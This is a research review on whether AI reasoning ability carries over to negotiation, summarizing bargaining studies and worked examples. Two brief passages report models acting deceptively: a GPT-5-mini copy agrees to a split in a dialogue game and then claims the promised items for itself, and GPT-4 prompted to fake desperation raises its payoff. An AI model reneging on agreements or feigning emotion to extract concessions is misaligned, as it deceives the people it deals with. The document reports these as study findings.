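# Whether AI Reasoning Ability Carries Over to Negotiation and Coordination Among People

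## The question and the ideas it depends on

Language models have become very strong at mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. Whether that strength carries over to negotiating, persuading, cooperating and mediating is a separate question, because their outcomes depend on what other people want, believe and will accept. The answer matters to companies that already let AI systems bargain for them. It also matters to arguments about AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) and decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others), since a system that reasons better than any person may still need people's agreement.

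A recent mathematical proof illustrates the checkable side of the contrast. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that an independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, which didn't require anyone to understand it first. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty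 of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, bases its verdict on four criteria: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Machines can verify the last three, but the first requires human judgment, and experts had already vetted the statement before Alpöge's proof arrived.

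A negotiation has no such statement to check against. A deal is a solution only if the other party accepts it, and what would persuade them is in their own mind and can change during the conversation. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), who built one of the earlier test platforms for bargaining models, noted in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* that a standard benchmark is a fixed list of questions, whereas a bargaining partner can reply with a new proposal or a different argument. They also pointed out that a negotiation still ends in something measurable, such as a price. This makes experiments on the question possible.

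### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, summarizes how these models developed. In 2022 researchers showed that asking a model to write out its steps improved its arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had trained its o1 models to do this routinely, trying strategies and detecting their own mistakes. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes similar ones more likely.

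Mathematics suits that method because the reward is easy to compute. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that math problems are well-posed, their solutions are unambiguous, and checking an answer often means comparing a single number. A developer can also reward points in a bargaining game, but how many points a move earns depends on who the other player is.

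Reasoning effort is how much computation a model spends on intermediate steps for one answer. Users can often set it. OpenAI's reasoning models, for instance, accept values from "none" to "max". The steps can make a large difference on questions whose answers can be checked. *Exstill* cites a small open model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, whose score on a graduate-level science test was 41.7 when it answered directly and 55.9 when it reasoned first.

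### Four roles

An AI can be "good at negotiation" in several ways, depending on whose side it is on. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* summarizes a framework by Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt that sorts the possibilities by the AI's position. The AI can be in front of a party as its agent, beside or behind it as coach or support, or between the parties as mediator. Sorting by what counts as success is more useful for asking whether reasoning ability carries over to negotiation.

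An AI delegate negotiates on behalf of one party, and it succeeds if that party ends up better off. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Project Deal, an Anthropic demonstration, employees' Claude agents traded real personal belongings without human intervention.

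A persuader tries to change what a person believes or does. Persuasion need not involve a deal, and the person need not gain from the change.

An AI can also be a participant in a shared problem, with its own stake in the outcome and its own choice about whether to contribute. In that role, a high individual score can be a bad sign, because the AI may have earned it by leaving the other participants worse off.

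An AI mediator helps several parties reach agreement without acting for any one of them, and it succeeds when the parties themselves accept the terms. Skill at extracting concessions from the other side helps a delegate but nearly disqualifies a mediator, so a single "negotiation score" for a model would leave out most of what a prospective user needs to know.

### What a deal is worth

Suppose Ruth and Omar are closing their catering business and still have to settle who gets the van and the client list. Ruth values the van at 8 points and the client list at 2. Omar values the van at 2 and the client list at 8. If they cannot agree, they will go to court, which each expects to be worth 3 points after legal fees.

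That 3 is each party's walk-away value, what a party gets if there is no deal. Negotiation writers call the option that gives a party this value (here, going to court) the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* introduced the term. The surplus is what a deal gives the parties beyond their walk-away values.

The obvious fair deal is to halve everything, so Ruth and Omar alternate weeks with the van and take half the clients each. Each then gets 4 + 1 = 5 points, 2 more than in court, for a total surplus of 4. If Ruth instead takes the van and Omar takes the clients, neither gives up anything they care much about, and each gets 8 points, for a total surplus of 10. Moving from the first deal to the second is value creation, which means finding terms that enlarge the total surplus.

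Value claiming means getting a larger share of the surplus for one's own side. Suppose Ruth bargains hard and gets the van plus five-eighths of the clients. She has 9.25 points, while Omar has exactly 3 and is indifferent between signing and suing.

| Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Halve both | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Trade | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Ruth takes the van and 5/8 of the clients | 9.25 | 3 | 6.25 |

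Compared with the trade, Ruth gained 1.25 points and Omar lost 5. Claiming destroyed value here because it moved clients from Omar to Ruth, who valued them less. If they could also pay each other in cash, Ruth could keep to the trade and demand a payment instead, and the total would stay at 10 however they split it. So an experimenter has to record both the size of the surplus and the split, since a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

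Walk-away values affect a negotiation even when nobody walks away. Suppose a rival firm offers Ruth a position worth 6 points to her, while nothing about the van or the clients changes. She would now reject halving, which gives her only 5. The trade still works, but its surplus has dropped from 10 to 7, and Ruth can credibly ask for more.

Finding the trade is easy for someone who can see all the numbers, but Ruth and Omar can't. To discover it, one of them has to reveal which item matters more to them, and whoever does so first invites the other to demand more in return. David Lax and James Sebenius, two negotiation scholars, call this the negotiator's dilemma. Tactics for claiming value get in the way of creating it, and people who openly try to create value are exposed to people who claim it. (An endorsement quoted on the Program on Negotiation's *David Lax & James Sebenius* page credits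 the pair with coining the phrase "creating and claiming value".) Better reasoning may help Ruth guess what Omar wants. It helps less with private information, meaning facts about a party's own values or options that the others cannot see, when Omar has a motive to misreport his. It also helps less with commitment problems, in which a deal that everyone prefers fails because some party could not be held to it later.

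### A shared pot

Ruth and Omar each do better by signing the trade than by refusing it. In a social dilemma, by contrast, each party does best by not contributing, yet all do worse if nobody contributes than if everyone does.

The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tests language models on a form of the game in which four players start with 100 points each and choose either to give all 100 to a common pot or to keep them. The pot is then doubled and split evenly among all four players. If everyone gives, the pot of 400 becomes 800 and each player ends with 200. If nobody gives, each ends with the original 100. If three players give and one free-rides, the free-rider keeps 100 and gets a quarter of the doubled pot of 600, for a total of 250, while the givers end with 150 each.

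| Other players who give | A player who gives gets | A player who keeps gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row the keeper is 50 points ahead, because each point in the pot turns into two but only half a point comes back to the player who put it there. A model that works this out might keep its points because keeping always scores higher, or contribute them because four players who all keep will finish with 100 each when they could have had 200. Which it does depends on its disposition, meaning what it tends to choose as distinct from what it can work out. More reasoning ability therefore doesn't obviously mean more cooperation.

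### What transfer means

Transfer happens when improving one ability also improves another that nobody trained directly. Huan and colleagues measure it with a transferability index. For each benchmark, they divide a model's improvement after training by its score before training, then average these fractions within each group of tasks. The index is another group's average divided by the average for mathematics, times 100. An index of 100 means the other tasks improved proportionally as much as mathematics did, and a negative index means they got worse.

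They then ran an experiment that fits this definition, training copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems only. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with the correct answer as the reward. Another learned by imitating worked solutions from a larger model. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 for the first copy and to 49.8 for the second. Despite these similar gains, the copies moved in opposite directions on four tasks that need little step-by-step reasoning, such as answering questions in conversation and following instructions. The first rose from 45.7 to 53.2 (an index of +29.3), while the second fell to 21.1 (an index of −41.2).

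The positive figure deserves less weight than it seems to. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from one benchmark of conversational questions, where the base model scored only 10.0, so almost any improvement looks proportionally large. Without that benchmark, the index falls to about 5. Instruction-following barely improved, from 69.2 to 70.0. None of the four tasks involves another party with something at stake.

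Transfer is uneven even among subjects whose answers can be checked. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training a small model on any of four kinds of data raised its mathematics scores, but its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly with training on logic and puzzles. Transfer may also run in the reverse direction, since *MARO* (2026) reports that training models in simulated social interaction raised their mathematics scores. If that result holds up, a model that is good at both mathematics and bargaining might be good at mathematics because it learned to bargain.

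### Three comparisons

The cleanest test would be to train a model on mathematics alone and then test how well it negotiates. Much of the evidence on negotiation instead comes from finished models, which researchers can compare in three ways.

Researchers can compare different models. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in three tiers of capability, play buyer and seller negotiating a supply contract. This kind of comparison shows whether stronger models get better results, which may be all that someone choosing a model needs to know. It cannot show that reasoning is the cause, because stronger models usually also differ from weaker ones in size and training data. Liang and Xu acknowledge this problem and add a run with three sizes of one model family, Qwen3. That removes the differences between providers, but Alibaba has not disclosed the size of the largest model.

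A second approach compares the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. The model's trained parameters stay the same, so size and training data can't explain a difference in results. The comparison isolates the effect of working through the steps when answering, which is narrower than transfer. If training on mathematics also improved the answers the model gives without reasoning, both conditions share that benefit and the comparison misses it. A null result therefore doesn't rule out transfer, and a positive one shows that reasoning helps but not that mathematics taught the model to reason well.

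The switch is also easy to get wrong. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) documents that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 has separate settings for effort and thinking. If a request specifies neither, the model runs at high effort with adaptive thinking, so thinking has to be turned off explicitly. Defaults differ between models, even those from the same company, so an experimenter who leaves the setting blank and reports "no reasoning" may have tested the model with reasoning on.

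The third comparison runs one model at several effort levels. If reasoning drives an outcome, more reasoning should move the outcome further, at least up to a point. Liang and Xu tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 720 negotiations split evenly between low, medium and high effort. The average number of rounds fell from 2.95 at low effort to 2.53 at high. The share of the available surplus that the parties found did not change significantly (97.2% at low effort and 97.7% at high), and neither did the split between buyer and seller. Because the model already found 97% of the surplus at low effort, there was almost no room for more reasoning to increase that share. Higher effort did help on a measure that penalized delay, where the share of the surplus captured rose from 70.7% at low effort to 78.5% at high.

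Effort levels have no common unit, so one company's "high" may be another's "medium". For this reason, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between harms, compares settings only within each model. Several of its models changed their choices as effort rose, but the study found no steady relation that held for all of them. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), extra effort made no significant difference on two tests of theory of mind (working out what other people believe, want or feel). The paper suggests that long reasoning hurts performance only on more complex tasks. A study needs more than two effort levels to distinguish results that stay flat from results that rise and then fall.

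### Confounds

Other training is the most serious confound in comparisons across models. A developer that improves a model's mathematics between versions may also have trained it to bargain. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes one way to do this, using reinforcement learning in six negotiation and coordination games, including price haggling, a job interview and scheduling. A model trained this way could score well in negotiation without any transfer from mathematics. Conversely, a model trained to be agreeable may concede early however well it reasons.

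Testing with people is expensive and slow, so many experiments use a second language model to play the human counterpart. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real participants on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which raised the tested agents' success rates above what they achieved with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which included participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

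A simulated user can also favor one agent over others. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give kinder feedback to one chosen agent. The agents' scores and rankings shifted, and none of the four evaluation suites tested detected the cause. These studies concern agents that help users with tasks, where both sides broadly want the same thing. In bargaining, a real counterpart has reasons to resist, so an overly cooperative simulator could easily distort the results more.

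Self-play, in which copies of the same model take both sides, costs the least to run. It can show whether a model finds good trades with a like-minded partner, but it is a poor measure of skill at claiming value, since whatever one copy wins the other loses. When Liang and Xu had Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargain with itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the surplus. Because the same model played both sides, this split reflects how differently Qwen3-Max behaves as buyer and as seller, not a difference in reasoning ability.

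Roles and turn order also complicate contests between different models. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' trading games, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 moved second, but Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second. Both models are long out of date, but an experiment that tests only one turn order can still produce a seemingly clear ranking that the opposite order would reverse.

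Prompts can affect negotiation results more than any other factor. Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, and its payoff against an ordinary GPT-4 rose by 20%. Liang and Xu varied the level of patience stated in each agent's instructions, and this accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on an international competition in which entrants wrote and revised prompts for negotiating agents. The prompts' warmth, dominance and planning all affected the results. When two models are tested with different prompts, the difference in their results therefore depends partly on who wrote the prompts.

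The last confound is arithmetic. In many bargaining tests, a player's score is the number of each item obtained times its point value, added up, and some of the questions require little more than computing that sum. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) divided negotiation into four abilities: understanding the situation, following the dialogue, inferring the partner's preferences, and producing coherent and strategically sound replies. They noted that a simple rule-based program could answer all of their opening questions about the situation, such as how many items there were or the most points a player could get. Liang and Xu's agents received the payoff formulas and the odds in the prompt, so the experiment tests how well a model plays a game that someone has already written down for it.

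That is still part of negotiating. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did. But this part of negotiating is the most like a mathematics problem, so improvement at it is weak evidence of any skill with people. Kwon and colleagues found a gap between the two skills in a single model. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, answered 81% of the opening questions correctly, but when it judged from the finished conversation how satisfied the human players were with their deals, its ratings correlated with the players' own at only 0.3.

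## Finding deals that leave both sides better off

Mathematical ability is most likely to carry over to value creation, if it carries over to any part of negotiation. Once Ruth and Omar know each other's point values, a short program could list the possible divisions and pick the one with the highest total.

People often miss deals that would leave both sides better off. In a 1996 analysis of 32 studies, Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec looked at issues on which both parties wanted the same outcome. They found that the parties settled on a different outcome in one in five agreements (cited in Yang and Nyarko, 2026, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*).

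Yang and Nyarko give two reasons why negotiators miss good deals. First, the negotiator's dilemma leads both sides to hide what they want. Second, even when they know each other's priorities, a deal with many connected issues can have too many possible packages to search. Better reasoning should help more with the search than with getting both sides to reveal what they want, so an experiment with an unusually candid partner will tend to overstate how much reasoning can help.

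### Three games with reasoning on and off

The most direct test is *The Price of Thought* (October 2025), in which Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had language models play three dialogue games with copies of themselves in English, German and Italian, with reasoning on and off.

Deal or No Deal resembles Ruth and Omar's problem. Two players divide a few items, such as a book, two hats and two balls, and each sees only its own point values. They exchange up to five messages each, and then each privately submits the items it claims. Each player scores the value of its claimed items unless the claims overlap, in which case both get zero. In half of the 40 games, each player is instructed to maximize its own score, and in the other half, the combined score.

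In the game Clean Up, the players have no conflict of interest. Each has a grid with three to seven objects on it, cannot see the other's grid, and must move objects until the two grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, two players in a sinking balloon must agree which of 15 or 35 items to keep without exceeding a weight limit. Choosing the best load for one player is the knapsack problem, a standard computer science problem. The negotiation adds a second player who values the items differently, and each player's values are private. In the hard version, the two players rank the items in opposite orders.

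Each game's score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games that the models completed within the rules multiplied by the average quality of those games. Quality means something different in each game. When Deal or No Deal players pursue their own interests, it depends on how close the deal is to Pareto optimal. A deal is Pareto optimal if no change could make one side better off without making the other worse off. To calculate quality, Hakimov and colleagues take the most that one player could still gain without the other losing anything, divide it by the highest score any player could get, and subtract the result from 1.

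For Ruth and Omar, halving everything scores 62.5, because one of them could still gain 3.75 points out of a possible 10 without the other losing any. The trade scores 100. So does the deal in which Ruth takes the van and five-eighths of the clients, and so would giving her everything, because this measure counts only missed gains and ignores how the points are divided. Air Balloon uses a kind of average that drops when one player does much worse than the other, so a lopsided deal loses points there.

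| Model (English games) | Deal or No Deal, on / off | Clean Up, on / off | Air Balloon, on / off | Average, on / off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 / 32.3 | 99.8 / 75.2 | 98.0 / 80.1 | 95.2 / 62.5 |
| Claude 4 | 94.4 / 90.1 | 85.5 / 81.9 | 83.8 / 26.2 | 87.9 / 66.1 |
| Qwen-3 | 57.9 / 22.5 | 87.9 / 35.8 | 88.7 / 0 | 78.2 / 19.4 |
| Llama-70B | 24.3 / 43.5 | 4.1 / 28.1 | 2.3 / 40.9 | 10.2 / 37.5 |

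GPT-5 gained about 33 points in English and 31.4 on average across the three languages. Reasoning added nearly 400% to the cost according to the abstract, which would make it almost five times as expensive, but only almost four times according to the main text.

Only the GPT-5 and Claude rows compare a model with itself. The Qwen-3 row compares two separately trained versions, and the Llama row compares Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with a version trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. That version did worse in all three English games but slightly better in one German and one Italian game. Twelve of its 20 cooperative English games of Deal or No Deal failed because one player submitted a claim before the players had agreed on anything. Hakimov and colleagues attribute its drop in Air Balloon to weaker instruction-following, since the quality of completed games mostly improved. The copy that Huan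 and colleagues trained by imitation had a similar decline outside mathematics.

Much of GPT-5's improvement with reasoning in Deal or No Deal came from submitting the deals it had agreed to, rather than from finding better ones. Without reasoning, two copies often agreed on a division in conversation and then submitted a different one. This ended 23 of 38 English games with zero points for both players, compared with 2 of 39 with reasoning. In one German game, a copy of GPT-5-mini offered its partner four magnets and proposed to keep a flower and a shovel. The partner agreed, but the first copy then claimed the magnets for itself, and the partner claimed everything.

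When the claims did fit together, GPT-5's deals were about equally good with or without reasoning. In the English games where each player looked after its own interests, 95% ended in agreement with reasoning, and average quality was 88. Without reasoning, the figures were 28% and 26. Dividing quality by agreement gives about 93 per deal in both conditions, although the figure without reasoning comes from only five deals. Claude 4 rarely submitted the wrong division, and reasoning added only four points to its score in this game.

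Air Balloon gives better evidence of value creation. Each player's result is a percentage of what it could get by choosing the load alone. In the games with opposite preferences, reasoning raised GPT-5's results for both players, from 80% to 90% for one and from 66% to 76% for the other. The arithmetic is hard enough that better memory of what the players had agreed is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

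Qwen-3 and GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, could solve the knapsack problem for themselves but tended to repeat the same proposal when the other player wanted something different. With reasoning on, one Qwen-3 player averaged 93 and the other 63. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning carried over less well to finding common ground than the stronger models' reasoning did. GPT-5 repeated itself less and replaced disputed items until the two lists converged.

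Self-play, in which a model is paired with a copy of itself, makes coordination easier. In Clean Up, when a planned square was occupied, both copies sometimes moved the object to the same neighboring square without telling each other. They scored well because they had the same habits, but a human partner might have chosen a different square.

In the 20 English games of Deal or No Deal where GPT-5 reasoned and played for itself, it became more guarded and never gave its exact values, but it never misrepresented them either. That honesty made disclosure safer. The experiment therefore shows how well GPT-5 finds a deal with a partner that doesn't lie, but not what would happen if the partner falsely claimed to value the hats highly to get more in return for giving them up.

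### A supply contract with a known best answer

Liang and Xu's study of supply-chain bargaining more clearly separates how large the surplus is from how it is divided. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40.

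The quantity determines the total surplus. An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if a customer buys it, so it is worth making if the chance of selling it is above one half. The best quantity is therefore 80 units when demand is high, for an expected surplus of about $2,161, and 40 units when demand is low, for about $961. The payment only moves money from buyer to seller, so a side that negotiates it badly loses money to the other without reducing the total.

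Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a game-theoretic solution in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and rationally updates those beliefs from the other side's offers. For example, when the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts and a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer, so the seller learns the buyer's demand from the response. Agreement takes an average of 1.25 rounds in equilibrium, but the models took 2.98 in the main self-play experiment, which covered 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations.

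| Model tier | Share of possible surplus found | Average rounds | Deals that lost money for one side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The flagship models took longer because they kept making and rejecting proposals, while weaker models settled for an early one. They found about 7.9 percentage points more of the surplus than the baseline models. In Liang and Xu's breakdown of the losses, roughly 3.2 of those points came from deals that no longer fell through, 1.7 from avoiding loss-making contracts, and 3.0 from choosing better quantities.

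A contract can lose money for one side without reducing the two sides' combined profit. One buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units, the best quantity for the two sides combined. In its private reasoning, the buyer described a small profit margin, but it could expect to earn only about $2,161 from the units. It stood to lose $239, while the seller took more than the entire surplus. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and assured the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. Of 138 such errors, 109 were buyers paying more than they could expect to earn. Buyers have a harder calculation than sellers because they must account for uncertain demand, not just a unit cost.

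These are arithmetic failures, and they were concentrated in the two models without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini made loss-making deals 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20.0%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was also in the baseline tier but could reason, made them 2.9% of the time and found 98.7% of the surplus, about as much as the flagships. This suggests that reasoning mattered more than tier, but the two models without it were also the oldest. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-14B, which is newer than Qwen2.5-14B but has the same number of parameters, made loss-making deals 5.4% of the time. Either reasoning or better training could explain the improvement.

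The effort test on GPT-5.2 cannot settle this, because reasoning was on at every effort level. After Liang and Xu accounted for the cost of delay, the share of the surplus captured rose by about six percentage points from low to medium effort. The further gain from medium to high was less than two points and not statistically significant. The buyer's share fell from 41.4% at low effort to 36.5% at high, which was also not significant. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which tested eight models on tasks other than negotiation, found that higher effort often raised overall success, but models sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort.

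### The provider and the split

How the surplus was split depended on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves (self-play), buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then had the three companies' flagship models bargain with each other in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. As sellers, Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 kept 43%, and Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. Each had found at least 98% of the available surplus in self-play, so Qwen3-Max could work out a good contract even though it kept little of the surplus as a seller.

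Capability predicted how the surplus was split between models from the same company. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 selling to GPT-5.2. That advantage could disappear between models from different companies. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus, whereas Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to respond passively with a price that covered its costs plus a margin. The differences between companies persisted when Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, so they aren't simply a matter of how politely each model writes.

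Training data, reward criteria or safety tuning could each produce such habits, and the study doesn't identify which did. Nine models are also too few to establish a lasting ranking of companies, especially since Alibaba's three ranged from 53% to 91% for the buyer. But the results fit a distinction between reasoning ability and disposition, because the models were about equally good at finding the surplus and differed in their tendency to give it away.

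### How much of the gain is calculation

In the test without conversation, where models could exchange only numeric offers, the flagship models found 98.3% of the surplus, compared with 98.9% when they could talk. For all nine models together, the figure fell from 95.4% with conversation to 92.8% without it. In this game, then, the strongest models created nearly all of the value by calculating and trying out offers. Conversation added very little, partly because the prompt had already given them the formulas.

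AI agents seem to do much worse in games where the best deal depends on learning the other side's priorities. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports on 160 negotiations between agents, of which 96.2% ended in agreement. Only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. The agents could exchange proposals fluently without working out what their partner wanted. Even on the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, 76.6% of deals settled on a different one. Thompson and Hrebec's figure for people was one in five. The tasks differ, but being free of human rivalry clearly wasn't enough for the agents to avoid the human problem.

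Uncertainty also makes mutually beneficial deals harder to find. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents playing customer and supplier wrote fairly efficient contracts when the environment had no randomness. In one highly random environment, only three of nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. Overall, agents accepted deals that made them worse off 15.1% of the time, and a simple model that made concessions step by step outperformed them. These results weaken any claim that AI has already mastered the arithmetic of negotiation. Liang and Xu's flagship models handled one kind of uncertain demand almost perfectly, but they had the formula for it.

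The newest models in Liang and Xu's study are GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, and developers have since surpassed all three. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, in bargaining with simulated suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. In the older studies, failure to reach a deal accounted for a large part of the difference between strong and weak models. However, the benchmark covers only price, so it cannot show whether newer models are better at finding trades across several issues.

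### Would it survive with a person opposite?

Some of the gain in AI reasoning ability should carry over to negotiation. An AI delegate that reasons well can calculate whether a contract loses money without the other side's cooperation. But it can find a trade that benefits both sides only if the other side reveals enough information.

Even replacing one AI partner with another can reduce the value created. Qwen3-Max found 98.7% of the surplus with a copy of itself, but only 94.0% when selling to Gemini-3-Pro and 91.9% when selling to GPT-5.2, although its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in all three pairings. A person would differ from Qwen3-Max far more than another language model does.

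There is some direct evidence that a model can find value people have missed, though in a more favorable role than negotiating on someone's behalf. In January 2026 Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After each pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised version, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. GPT-4.1 added terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer, which few of the original deals mentioned.

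GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and finding these additions took no difficult search. The procedure made it safer for people to share information, because a buyer who reveals an urgent deadline after settling the price can no longer be charged more for it. This suggests that, at least in a simple sale, a lack of disclosure limits deals more than a lack of reasoning ability. The size of the gain is uncertain, since Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction and acceptance, not the points each party gained. The comparison group also had no interview, and being interviewed might have raised satisfaction by itself.

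A delegate bargaining for one side would have a harder time getting such candor. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), some studies find that results between AIs closely match those between AIs and people, while others find important differences. People may also treat an AI counterpart less favorably whatever it proposes. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labeled as AI in mixed groups got into a deal 83.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for players labeled as human, and they received about 12% less when they were included.

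## Getting the larger share of a deal

Even after Ruth has found the best trade, she doesn't know how little Omar would accept. To get the van and five-eighths of the clients, which would leave Omar no better off than in court, she first has to infer that he expects only 3 points from court. Then she has to choose a strategy that uses this, such as opening with a demand for the van and nearly all the clients and conceding clients slowly. Finally, she has to carry it out over several turns while Omar pushes back, bluffs, or does something that shows her guess was wrong.

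The final split doesn't show which step failed. Two studies from May 2026 try to identify the step by giving models information they would normally have to guess.

### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B play both the buyer and the seller of a car, reasoning before each turn. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date, and each had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice on how to exploit it, such as demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed.

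Scores run from 0, for the worst contract the rules allowed, to 1, for a side's ideal contract. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer, whose gain of 0.069 probably isn't due to chance. The gain was almost identical (0.070) when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The seller's loss of 0.044 is small enough to be due to chance.

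The agents had noticed the information. Before anyone made an offer, one informed buyer wrote in its private reasoning that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, so the trade-in and down payment were good terms to seek concessions on. By the middle of the negotiation, roughly 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's main priorities was correct. This is weak evidence that the model can infer preferences, because those priorities were listed in its prompt. Agents without the list did better than chance, which is a much lower standard.

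Agents had trouble using what they knew. When they moved an offer toward what they thought the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price as sellers whose buyers gave way, with an average difference of less than $1,000. The final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

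Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write out a trade before each offer, listing something to give, something to demand, and the package. The deals came no closer to being Pareto optimal, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. In one negotiation, the agents made proposals that were sensible individually but did not build on each other. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

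The setup gave agents little reason to hold out for better terms. Their instructions stressed that "making a deal is important", and walking away was worth the same as the worst permitted contract, so nearly any deal was better than none. Both models also used reasoning throughout, so the experiment shows what reasoning models failed to do in 2026 but not whether they would have done worse without it.

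### Haggling with a program

Many negotiation benchmarks make models play each other, as *PieArena* (2026) does with business-school cases, so each result depends partly on an opponent whose workings nobody can see. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opponent with a program that uses formulas to decide what to offer and whether to accept. A language model only puts those decisions into words. The researchers therefore know the program's price limit, urgency and bargaining stance, and can calculate a near-optimal strategy against it.

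Thirteen models each took part in 1,800 negotiations over a single price, using the highest reasoning effort where a model supported it. In a third of the negotiations, no deal could benefit both sides, and the models almost never agreed to one. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the deals that were possible. The models differed much more in how much of the surplus they took, meaning the gap between the buyer's and seller's price limits. Claude Opus 4.6 took 69%, while ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of possible deals but took only 52%. GPT-4o-mini took 19%, half as much as a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its price limit with every offer.

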